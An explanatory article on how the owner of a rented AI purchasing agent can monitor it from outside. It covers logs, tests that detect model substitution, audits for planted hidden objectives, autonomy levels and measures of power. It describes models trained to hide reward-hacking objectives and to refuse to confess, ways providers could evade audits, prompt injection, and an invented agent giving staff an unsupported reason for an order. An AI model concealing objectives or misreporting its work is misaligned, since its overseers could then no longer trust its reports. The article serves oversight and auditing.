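# Monitoring an autonomous AI agent from outside: what its owner can and cannot observe

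## The agent, its owner and the records between them

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal over several steps, using software tools to act. A chatbot returns text and waits, whereas Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as running in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Definitions differ somewhat. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose among its tools, write to a computer as well as read from it, and work from a loosely specified request.

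An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for (economists say "principal"). Many owners rent their agents rather than build them. They choose some of the settings, see what the agent does and learn some of the results. Monitoring from outside means using records of these settings, actions and results to judge what the agent can do, which outcome its choices serve, how it would behave in a new situation, and whether any of this has changed.

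In an invented example, a small pump repair firm rents an AI agent from a software vendor to do its purchasing. The agent places about 200 orders a month with three suppliers, A, B and C. Its assigned goal is to keep the workshop supplied with parts, delivered on time and at the lowest cost. The software holds any order above $2,000 until the owner approves it. The owner can read the order ledger (item, supplier, price, delivery date), a log of the agent's tool calls, and the agent's messages to staff.

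### The parts of an agent and who controls them

The core of an agent is a model, which a developer has trained on large amounts of data and which produces each next step as text. Few companies make these models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the software around the model. It feeds the model its instructions, turns its outputs into tool calls, stores its memory and controls when the loop stops. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the scaffold from the environment (the files, websites and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent). The scaffold affects how well an agent works, sometimes greatly. Liu cites a result in which GPT-3.5,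 an early model, solved 48.1% of the exercises in a coding test by itself and 95.1% inside an iterative loop, more than the stronger GPT-4 solved in a single attempt. Those exercises were short, and the size of the gain may differ on long office tasks. Liu also cites WildClawBench, a newer test that runs the same tasks with different scaffolds from real products. Its results also change with the scaffold, so an owner who knows only the model's name knows rather little about the agent.

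The last items on the list are tools, memory and permissions. Permissions determine which actions the agent can take. In Anthropic's products, a user can mark each action as always allowed, allowed after approval, or blocked. For example, a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it at the invented firm |
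|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the next step | The model developer; the agent vendor picks the version |
| Scaffold | Runs the loop and writes the log | The agent vendor, apart from the instructions the owner types in |
| Tools | Fetch quotes, place orders | The suppliers and software firms that run them; the owner decides which to connect |
| Memory | Keeps notes from one task to the next | The vendor sets the format; the owner can erase it but not always read it |
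| Permissions | Allow, hold or block each action | The owner |

Only the last row belongs entirely to the owner. The vendor can move to a new model version overnight, and supplier B can rewrite its ordering service, without any setting changing at the firm. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns that it can be hard to find out what information an outside supplier's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. It advises organisations to ask suppliers for disclosures and logs of tool calls, and to narrow the agent's job where a supplier cannot provide them.

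Public documents do not fill the gap. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 items of safety information across the 30 agents in their index and found nothing public for 135 of those items. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model. A blank in the index means the researchers found no public information, so a paying customer may be able to get more by contract, though a firm with 200 orders a month is unlikely to have much leverage.

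### Four kinds of evidence

An owner's evidence comes in four kinds: settings, actions, outcomes and the agent's own statements.

Settings, which include the instructions, connected tools and permissions, are the only evidence available before the agent has done anything. They limit what the agent may do, but they don't show what it will choose within those limits. The purchasing agent's settings would permit it to send all 200 orders to A, or all of them to C. Some settings also constrain the agent more reliably than others. IMDA distinguishes rule-based controls from controls in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model may fail to follow an instruction to avoid orders above $2,000, but a rule-based check in the scaffold that holds such orders works whatever the model produces.

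Each entry in the log records an action, giving the tool, its inputs, the time and the result. The log omits the agent's reasons and the actions it could have taken but did not. The vendor also determines how complete the log is. When a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, scaffolds shorten the earlier history, which is called compaction. Liu counts this as an audit risk where the method is opaque or specific to one vendor, since someone reading the log later may be unable to tell which facts the model still had in its context when it chose an action. A similar difficulty arises when an agent passes work to subagents, which are helper agents that run in parallel, because, as Anthropic concedes, the work no longer appears as one thread of actions.

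Outcomes are hard to interpret because they depend on both the agent's decisions and events outside its control. Late parts may result from a poor choice of supplier or from a lorry strike that no buyer could have foreseen. The ledger also doesn't show orders that the agent should have placed but didn't, and some effects, such as a supplier's annoyance at constant haggling, don't appear in any ledger.

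An agent's statements are the easiest evidence to read but also the weakest. They include its messages, its summaries and the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they act. IMDA cautions that this written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent does. The same process produces both the action and the account of it, and nothing forces them to match. Statements are still worth keeping because they often contain claims that an owner can check against the other three kinds of evidence.

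In one order at the invented firm, the agent buys seals from B and writes to the workshop: "B had the earliest delivery date." The settings allowed it to buy from A, B or C, but the log contains quote requests only to A and B. According to the ledger, B charged 4% more than A had quoted and delivered two days late. The agent therefore had no basis for claiming that B's date was earlier than C's, and the owner learns this only by comparing the message with the log. The owner still doesn't know why the agent skipped C. The cause could be an old note in its memory, a fault in C's quoting service the week before, or a consistent bias towards B that the owner never asked for.

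Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes the record an owner observes as y = Γ(S, b, r, ε), where S is the agent's internal state, b its behaviour, r the result, and ε the limits on what anyone can observe. Γ is the process that turns these into the record the owner may see. In general y is not the same as S. Two agents in different states can leave identical records, and the owner cannot then tell them apart from those records. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it does not estimate how much a typical record leaves out.

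### Goals, options and powers

Monitoring an agent requires distinguishing its goals, its capabilities and the stakes, because each calls for different evidence. People often conflate the three when they discuss agents.

A goal is the outcome that best explains and predicts the agent's choices. It may differ from the goal that the owner assigned. The definition needs no claim about inner experience; Staufer and colleagues likewise use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation. An option is an action, or a sequence of actions, that the agent could take now, whether or not it ever does. Ordering seals from C is an option for the purchasing agent even if it has never once done so. Power is how far the agent's options let it determine what happens, including to those who depend on it. The purchasing agent has power over the workshop to the extent that its orders settle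 whether the mechanics have parts on Monday. (A formal measure of power belongs with the listing of options.)

The agent's goal, options and power can each change while the other two stay the same. If the agent starts to favour speed over price, its goal has changed, but it still has the same suppliers, the same limit and the same power over the workshop. If supplier A, which took orders by email, adds a web form for the same goods on the same terms, the agent gains an option but can't bring about anything it couldn't before. Power can change through a decision unrelated to the agent. If the workshop keeps two months of spare parts and the owner sells them to free the space, a missed order would now stop repairs within days. The agent then has more power over the workshop, although its goal and options are unchanged.

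Real changes seldom affect only one thing. Raising the spending limit to $5,000 lets the agent do more unaided and gives it more influence over the firm's cash. It also increases the agent's autonomy, because the owner no longer has a say over orders between the old limit and the new one.

### What "autonomous" can mean

Autonomy, in the sense most useful to an owner, is how far the agent decides and acts without the owner. It is always autonomy about some matter and relative to some party. Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, define it separately for each goal: an agent is autonomous with respect to a goal to the degree that no other agent intervenes in deciding how to pursue it. Their example is the thermostat, whose autonomy people argue about to no purpose. It keeps a room within a temperature range by itself but does not choose the temperature. Similarly,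 the purchasing agent picks the supplier for a $300 order alone, needs consent for a $3,000 one, and has no say in which pumps the firm repairs.

The other party need not be the owner, so an agent can be quite free of its owner's intervention but badly exposed to a supplier's. Barber and Martin list three ways to intervene in an agent's operation: changing its surroundings, influencing its beliefs and controlling its choice of tasks. Supplier B changes the agent's surroundings when it runs out of stock and influences its beliefs when it sends a quote. If an outsider hides an instruction in that quote and the model follows it (an attack known as prompt injection), the outsider has controlled the agent's choice of tasks.

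In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (1999), Huber proposed counting the layers of reasoning and representation between an outside influence and an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities, with a separate score for each. A score of zero means that outsiders can influence that part directly. Counting the layers requires a full description of the agent's internals, which Huber had for the system under study but the owner of a rented agent doesn't have. Barber and Martin likewise note that tracing an internal change to a particular intervention becomes especially difficult if the implementation is unknown.

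In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe use the term in a much stronger sense. They define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals from motivations, which are standing dispositions that do not derive from anything further. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. On this view autonomy is all or nothing, and relying on others to achieve its goals does not make an agent less autonomous. The purchasing agent, which took its goal from the firm, would qualify only if it could also generate goals of its own. Huber objected that an earlier version of the theory did not require the motivations to arise inside the agent, so an agent wholly under outside domination could still count as autonomous. The objection has some force for language models, since whatever standing dispositions they have come largely from a developer's training.

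Ferreira defines autonomy in terms of authority. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on the principal's behalf, which the principal creates and can revoke. An agent is delegated while a mandate is in force and autonomous otherwise. A self-driving car is delegated if its passenger sets the destination and can override the trip. The purchasing agent is also delegated, however rarely anyone checks on it. Ferreira uses "owner" to mean whoever keeps the agent running and can shut it down, which at the invented firm might be the vendor. If the firm closed and the vendor left the agent running with nobody in authority over it, the agent would become autonomous, though its log might look exactly the same.

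Product designers tend to use "autonomy" in a more practical sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability, and describes one imaginary research agent at all five levels with the same model, tools and environment. The purchasing agent can move through the levels in the same way.

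| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The invented agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; calls on the agent for help | Fetches quotes when the owner asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work; can edit it or take over at any time | Drafts orders that the owner can rewrite |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; can pause the agent but may have no way to take over | Plans the month's buying and asks whether price or speed matters more |
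| 4 | Approver | Clears blockers and signs off on consequential actions | Orders alone, but waits for approval above $2,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs; has an emergency off switch | Places all 200 orders without asking |

As the firm has set it up, the agent is at level 4. IMDA, which draws on the same ladder, gives payments above a predefined amount as an example of what a human should approve at that level. A level number in a vendor's brochure should be checked, because rival ladders use the same words for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, presents this ladder alongside the levels of Morris and colleagues (2023). The "consultant" is the human in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, but in Morris and colleagues' levels it is the AI, which takes on a substantive role only when a person calls on it.

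An agent can also have little ability and a good deal of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool. A far more capable agent that stops to ask for feedback has less autonomy.

The five levels describe how an agent is designed, but its use may differ, so researchers also measure autonomy in deployed agents. Suppose ten of the purchasing agent's 200 monthly orders exceed the limit and the owner approves each within seconds. The agent is at level 4 by design but close to level 5 in practice. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean that the owner has stopped reading the requests, or that the agent is buying well.

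## Finding out how the agent is built

The easiest way to learn how an agent works inside is to read what its developer discloses. The owner can then test whether the service still runs the model it started with. The last option is to examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) or its training data, but few vendors grant that access.

### What developers disclose

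Staufer and colleagues looked up 45 items of public information on each of their 30 agents, with a cut-off at the end of 2025, and then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Under a quarter responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. About two thirds of the safety items were blank for enterprise agents, which automate office work, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The invented firm's purchasing agent is an enterprise agent, so its owner should expect to find little public information about its safety.

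Developers publish more about what their agents can do than about how the agents fail. They published capability test results for nine of the 30 agents, but no internal safety test results for 25 of them. The researchers could document third-party testing for only three. Business vendors tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for office agents, has the usual compliance certificates, and an outside firm has tried to break into it, but HubSpot publishes neither the method nor the results. Such certificates help an owner judge whether outsiders could steal its data, but not whether a purchasing agent favours supplier B.

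Owners should also find out what record of the agent's work they will get. Ten of the agents give a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool calls. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reaches a usage limit. Nine let the customer choose among models from several providers, so the owner at least knows which model the agent runs on. Breeze picks the model automatically.

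Before signing, the invented firm should therefore ask its vendor for the exact model version and for notice of any change to it. It should also ask what text the scaffold adds to the owner's instructions, and how long the vendor keeps the full log. The vendor may not know all the answers. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent of this kind is a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, and that neither can fully see what the other contributed.

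In the European Union, the AI Act will entitle some owners to more information once its duties for high-risk systems begin to apply. The provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its work, instructions for use. These must cover the system's capabilities and limits, its expected accuracy, the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect and read its logs. The deployer must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Buying pump parts is not on the list, so the invented firm would still depend on its contract.

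### Testing whether the model has changed

A disclosed model name can go out of date without anyone telling the owner. The provider may retrain the model slightly (fine-tuning), store its weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation), or answer some requests with a cheaper model. Accidents can also change the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model.

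To check whether the model has changed, a tester sends a fixed prompt many times, stores the answers, repeats the process later and compares the two distributions. One answer from each time is not enough, because a model's output is partly random and an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently.

Suppose the owner of the invented purchasing agent writes a test case in which A offers a seal at $310 in six days and B offers it at $325 in four. With ordering switched off and the agent's memory erased before each run, the owner presents the case 100 times, and the agent picks B 60 times. Two months later it picks B 42 times in 100. Pooling the two batches gives a share of 102/200 = 0.51, and the test statistic is

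z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5.

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this wide in either direction would arise by chance about once in a hundred comparisons (p ≈ 0.01). For a single prompt chosen in advance, that is fair evidence of a change.

Now suppose that this was one of 50 test cases and the other 49 showed nothing. If the cases are independent, an unchanged agent would produce at least one gap this wide about 42% of the time. The usual correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a single case would need a p-value below 0.001. At 100 answers per batch, that requires a gap of about 23 percentage points, so 18 is no longer enough. The owner could repeat the suspicious case on its own, but the old version is no longer available to produce fresh answers for comparison. It is therefore wise to collect twice as many answers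 as needed on the first day and leave half of them unexamined.

Another way round the problem is to combine all the prompts in a single test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It compares how alike two answers are when both come from the same batch with how alike they are when one comes from each:

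MMD = E[k(before, before′)] + E[k(after, after′)] − 2 E[k(before, after)].

Here k scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, and E is the average over pairs. In the purchasing case, k can be 1 if both answers name the same supplier and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the first batch agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two from the second with probability 0.42² + 0.58² ≈ 0.513, and one from each with probability 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.484. The distance is 0.52 + 0.513 − 2 × 0.484 = 0.065, and identical distributions would give zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 0.065, the tester shuffles the answers between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches are at least that far apart.

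For longer texts, Gao and colleagues set k to the number of positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against a range of deliberate changes. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released. This comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama. An owner whose agent runs on a closed model has no such reference and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

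Later tests are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses services that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances that the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. Each request contains only the letter "x" and is limited to one token of output. The test averages each candidate token's log probability over a batch of requests, then takes the mean absolute difference between the averages from two batches. The averages vary somewhat even when nothing has changed, because other customers' requests share the same hardware and slightly alter the computation.

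They checked 189 endpoints over more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, but had no independent record of changes to check these against. Of the 37, 34 were in models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

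Most services return no log probabilities, but the later method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the model's first choice. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At a temperature of zero, an ordinary prompt should always give the same token, and a slight change to the model rarely alters it. On a border input, the answers alternate between the tied tokens, and even a slight change to the weights can break the tie so that only one still appears.

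To find such prompts, the tester sends many short random inputs three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. The tester records fifty answers to each of five of these prompts as a reference, and later takes three new answers to each as a check. If two tokens are still evenly tied, the three answers to one prompt agree by chance one time in four, but this happens on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 monitored endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the provider redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

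A dishonest provider could try to evade such checks by recognising test queries and treating them specially, or by mixing answers from the advertised model with answers from a substitute (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, responded with queries that have no telltale pattern. They rank each answer from the service among answers from an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

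Mixing is harder to catch, because honest providers also differ from one another in temperature, hidden instructions and penalties on repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes the two by examining individual answers. Using its own copy of the advertised model, the tester computes for each answer

z = (surprise of the answer − surprise the model would expect) / standard deviation,

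where the surprise of an answer is the sum, over its tokens, of the negative log probability. A provider's settings shift the scores of all the answers together, and the tester cancels this shift by adjusting one assumed temperature. A substitute model leaves some answers that stay surprising at any temperature. The tester counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more of them than honest settings produce.

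In the company's own evaluation, with 200 requests, one in ten of which went to a substitute, this method raised the alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. On short answers, the two older text-only tests had no power once *API-TAIL* had calibrated them to tolerate honest variation. But in one setting, the new test never detected a 10% share of answers from the previous release of the same model.

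| Test | What the tester needs | Reported price | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text, and a stored or official reference | Under $1 per audit | Low power against slight changes of precision |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them |
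| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | Text, at the lowest temperature | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | No border inputs found on 22% of endpoints |
| *API-TAIL* | Text, and the advertised model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes of computing | Can miss an older release of the same model |

All four tests assume that the tester can query the model directly. The owner of a rented agent usually has to go through the scaffold, which may not allow setting the temperature. The owner can still compare new answers with stored ones, but a change in the scaffold may cause an alarm as easily as a change in the model.

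An alarm also doesn't show that the change matters. Border inputs often reveal a single step of fine-tuning, which a buyer of pump parts might never notice. The invented firm could sensibly respond by going through the test cases that affect real money and asking the vendor what changed. The owner should also record the date, in case it later has to decide whether odd behaviour comes from a new goal or a new model.

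### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

A model that has not changed may still have had an unwanted tendency from the start. To test whether auditors could find one, researchers deliberately plant tendencies in models and have others search for them. This task is narrower than recovering an agent's whole world model from its behaviour, and the auditors' findings can be checked because the researchers know what they planted.

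Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an influential experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them identified the objective.

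The auditors' techniques included behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal computations) and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the data, since the one team without access to samples of it failed. One failure among four teams is weak evidence for the value of any one kind of access, because teams also differ in skill. The result is still discouraging for the invented firm, which gets no training data with its agent.

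Games between human teams are expensive, and players cannot repeat one once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator. They built 56 target models by combining 14 hidden behaviours with four training recipes, and trained all of them not to confess. The behaviours include constant flattery, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator questions a model at length and then submits ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess describes the hidden behaviour, which is a generous standard for an owner who would have to act on the result.

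The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when limited to what a person can do in a chat window. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many openings, which the target then continues as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity were less effective than this one. One of them, meant to push the target towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because targets then often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

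Tools also failed because the investigator used them badly. One tool let it have the target continue plain text, but when the investigator had to write the openings itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. An owner who hires an auditor should therefore ask how often the auditor's method has found a known flaw, because the owner can learn little about that from a list of tools.

Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group best resembles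 a commercial model with a tendency its developer did not intend.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improves on some of these results. It reports that a new way of altering a model's internal activity raised the discovery rate from 42–44% without such a tool to 83–91%. The test covered only the models that had learned from documents, which are easier to audit, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

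Questioning from outside seems to work best when the model's motives appear in its written reasoning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to recover planted biases about race, gender or age, and did best with race and worst with age. Without internal access, it succeeded more often when the model's written reasoning openly used the bias in a larger share of biased answers (a correlation of 0.79). If the purchasing agent prefers B, an auditor has a fair chance of finding the preference by reading the agent's reasoning if it appears there, but would otherwise have to infer it from the pattern of orders.

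In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a model on examples of the behaviour they suspected, letting only 3–25% of the parameters in a small add-on change. This revealed whether the model already had the behaviour, even where ordinary behavioural tests could not, presumably because a model that has it needs little training to show it. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but need not know what triggers it. For example, someone who suspected the purchasing agent's model of favouring one supplier could test for this without knowing under what conditions it happens.

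The method worked on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with planted behaviours, and it also found naturally occurring ones in models of 27 to 35 billion. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, so its practical value is still uncertain. A small firm could not run it on a rented agent, and could at most ask whether an independent auditor with access to the model had done so.

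### What full inspection cannot settle

Even an owner who had the weights, the scaffold's source code and the training data may be unable to predict whether the agent will always follow its rules. The computer scientists van Leeuwen and Wiedermann asked whether an observer who inspects and monitors a robot's program can always tell if the robot will obey a given set of formal rules in every interaction. Yampolskiy (2024) reports in *On monitorability of AI* that they reached both theoretical and practical impossibility results.

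The standard argument for theoretical results of this kind starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

No checker can always determine whether an agent will ever break a rule, such as a ban on buying from a certain supplier. For any program P, one could build an agent that runs P, orders nothing in the meantime, and buys from the banned supplier as soon as P stops. This agent breaks the rule if and only if P stops, so the checker would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. More access would not help, because the argument already assumes that the checker has the complete code.

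The conclusion rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. Programmers often prove things about how particular programs behave, and a developer can choose to build an agent from parts that are easy to check. The agent in the argument is also contrived, designed so that its behavior depends on an unsolved question.

The halting argument needs programs that might run for ever, but real agents have finite memory and run for a limited time, so the theorem may not apply to them. In principle, an owner could run a finite agent on every possible input and see what it does, but a language model has too many possible inputs for this to be practical. Gao and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3 as 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10^1277 different texts of 250 tokens.

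Yampolskiy claims more broadly that nobody can monitor advanced AI systems well enough to foresee all their capabilities before they appear. He argues that the parts of a complex system interact in unexpected ways, that people react too slowly to supervise it, and that using AI monitors would not solve the problem. These arguments do not prove his claim, and their strength depends on how much a monitor has to predict. His definition of monitorability requires accurate predictions for any input, but he accepts that the development of some specific capabilities may be predictable.

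An owner often needs to know something much more limited. At the invented firm, a rule in the scaffold holds any order above $2,000 for approval. If the vendor shows the owner the code, a programmer can confirm that every order passes through the rule and that the model cannot change it. No model output will then get a $2,500 order through without approval. But the rule applies to each order separately, so the agent could still buy the same goods in two orders of $1,250.

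## Listing what the agent can do and how much power that gives it

An owner can use a list of what an agent can do to see which mistakes are possible before any happen, and which permissions they could withdraw to prevent them.

### Making an option inventory

The owner starts with the settings and writes down every tool, credential (a password or key that opens an account), spending right, system and person within the agent's reach. For each entry, the owner also records what the agent can do with it, up to what limit, and who can withdraw it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parts of a scaffold that expand the actions a model can take from parts that improve its performance, such as memory and planning modules. The inventory should include both, because a planning module opens no new account but may let the agent finish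 a long sequence of steps that it used to get wrong.

Some tools are too broad to list as a single entry. For instance, a scaffold can let the model operate a computer's graphical interface, and the agent can then try anything a person at that screen could do. "Uses a browser" is therefore too vague, and the owner also has to list the accounts open in that browser.

Next, the owner follows each entry to whatever it opens in turn. A mailbox can receive the links that reset passwords for other accounts. A shared folder may contain a file of passwords. A bookkeeper who pays every invoice the agent forwards has in effect lent it some of her own spending rights. If R₀ is the list from the settings, each round produces a longer list:

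Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus everything that the entries in Rₖ open.

The owner stops when a round of listing adds nothing new. The owner also needs to check combinations, because an agent with both a password and an emailed code can open an account that neither would open alone.

Spending limits also add up across orders. The invented purchasing agent may spend $2,000 on an order without approval, so at 200 orders a month it can spend $400,000. If nothing limits the number of orders, there is no limit on its total spending.

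The owner should then test the list with harmless requests. An old credential may have expired, in which case the agent can do less than the settings suggest. More importantly, the owner should try things the agent supposedly can't do, such as opening a blocked website, and confirm that they fail.

Noting who can withdraw each entry shows where the owner's control ends. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs alone, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. At each step, the organisation that deploys the agent holds fewer of the controls. The invented firm can cancel its agent's login at supplier B, but B can add functions to the website behind that login without asking anyone.

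### Comparing the settings with the log

An owner could instead build the list from every action in the log. For the invented firm, the two methods might give these results.

| Entry | What the settings allow | What a year's log contains | What it opens in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Any part from A, B or C | Orders to all three, but never seals from C | Goods the firm has never bought |
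| Spending | $2,000 an order without approval | No unapproved order above $1,940 | $400,000 a month at 200 orders |
| Login at B's website | Placing orders | Orders | Changing the delivery address; adding users |
| Mailbox | Reading and sending | Messages to staff and to A | Anyone with an email address; password resets |
| Shared folder | Reading | Parts lists | An old file with the bookkeeper's bank login |
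| Currency converter | Not listed | 14 calls | An outside service that the vendor connected |

The log is shorter than the settings almost everywhere, but it also lists the currency converter, which is missing from the settings. The vendor had added it without telling the firm. An owner therefore needs both lists and should look into every entry that appears on only one.

The scaffold writes a log entry only when the agent calls a tool, so the log looks the same whether the agent couldn't do something or just didn't. The log can also miss options the agent rarely uses. If the agent has a 1-in-200 chance of using an option on each order, the chance that a month of 200 orders contains no example is 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. After a year of 2,400 orders without any use, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/2,400, or one order in 800. This bound holds only for conditions like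 those of the past year, so the owner can't use it to predict what the agent would do if B went bankrupt.

In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz define a robot's behaviour potential as the set of all paths that its algorithm would produce, from any starting state, within a time limit. This set includes more than the log but less than the full list of options. To illustrate it, they ran a simulated robot 50 times from one corner of a grid and treated the resulting paths as a sample of its behaviour potential. An agent's log is also such a sample, drawn mostly from ordinary weeks.

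The behaviour potential can still be smaller than the list of options. If nothing would ever lead the purchasing agent's algorithm to buy seals from C, that purchase is outside its behaviour potential but remains an option. The difference matters when an outsider gains control through a prompt injection, because they can make the agent do anything it is able to do, including things it would never have done by itself.

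### Empowerment

A long list of possible actions does not necessarily mean an agent is powerful. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv noted that different actions may have the same effect and one action may have several. They therefore proposed measuring an agent's power with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, instead of counting its actions. Their measure treats the agent's actions as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received.

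Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that one quantity reveals about another. For a sequence of actions A and the state S that follows, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before anyone knows the actions, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the greatest value this can take over all the ways in which the agent might choose among its sequences of n actions:

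E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S after n steps).

The agent's power is zero if nothing it does makes any difference, and it grows with the number of results the agent can reliably bring about.

The formula becomes much simpler when every sequence of actions has a certain outcome, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introduction also called *Empowerment*. Knowing the actions then leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(S | A) = 0 and only H(S) is left to maximise. H(S) is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. For example, an agent on an open grid that can move in four directions or stay put has 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions. These lead to only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.9 bits.

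Suppose the workshop needs one seal. The purchasing agent can order it from supplier A, B or C, by standard or express delivery, which gives six outcomes. It can also pass the decision to the owner or do nothing. That makes eight outcomes, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now suppose the owner also lets it edit the workshop's calendar, where it can schedule the pump's repair on any of four days. Each of the eight outcomes can occur with each of the four days, so the agent has 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. Supplier A's new web form adds nothing, because it leads only to outcomes the agent could already reach by email.

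Empowerment also depends on the situation. When C runs out of seals, the agent can reach only six of the eight outcomes, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, although nobody has changed its permissions.

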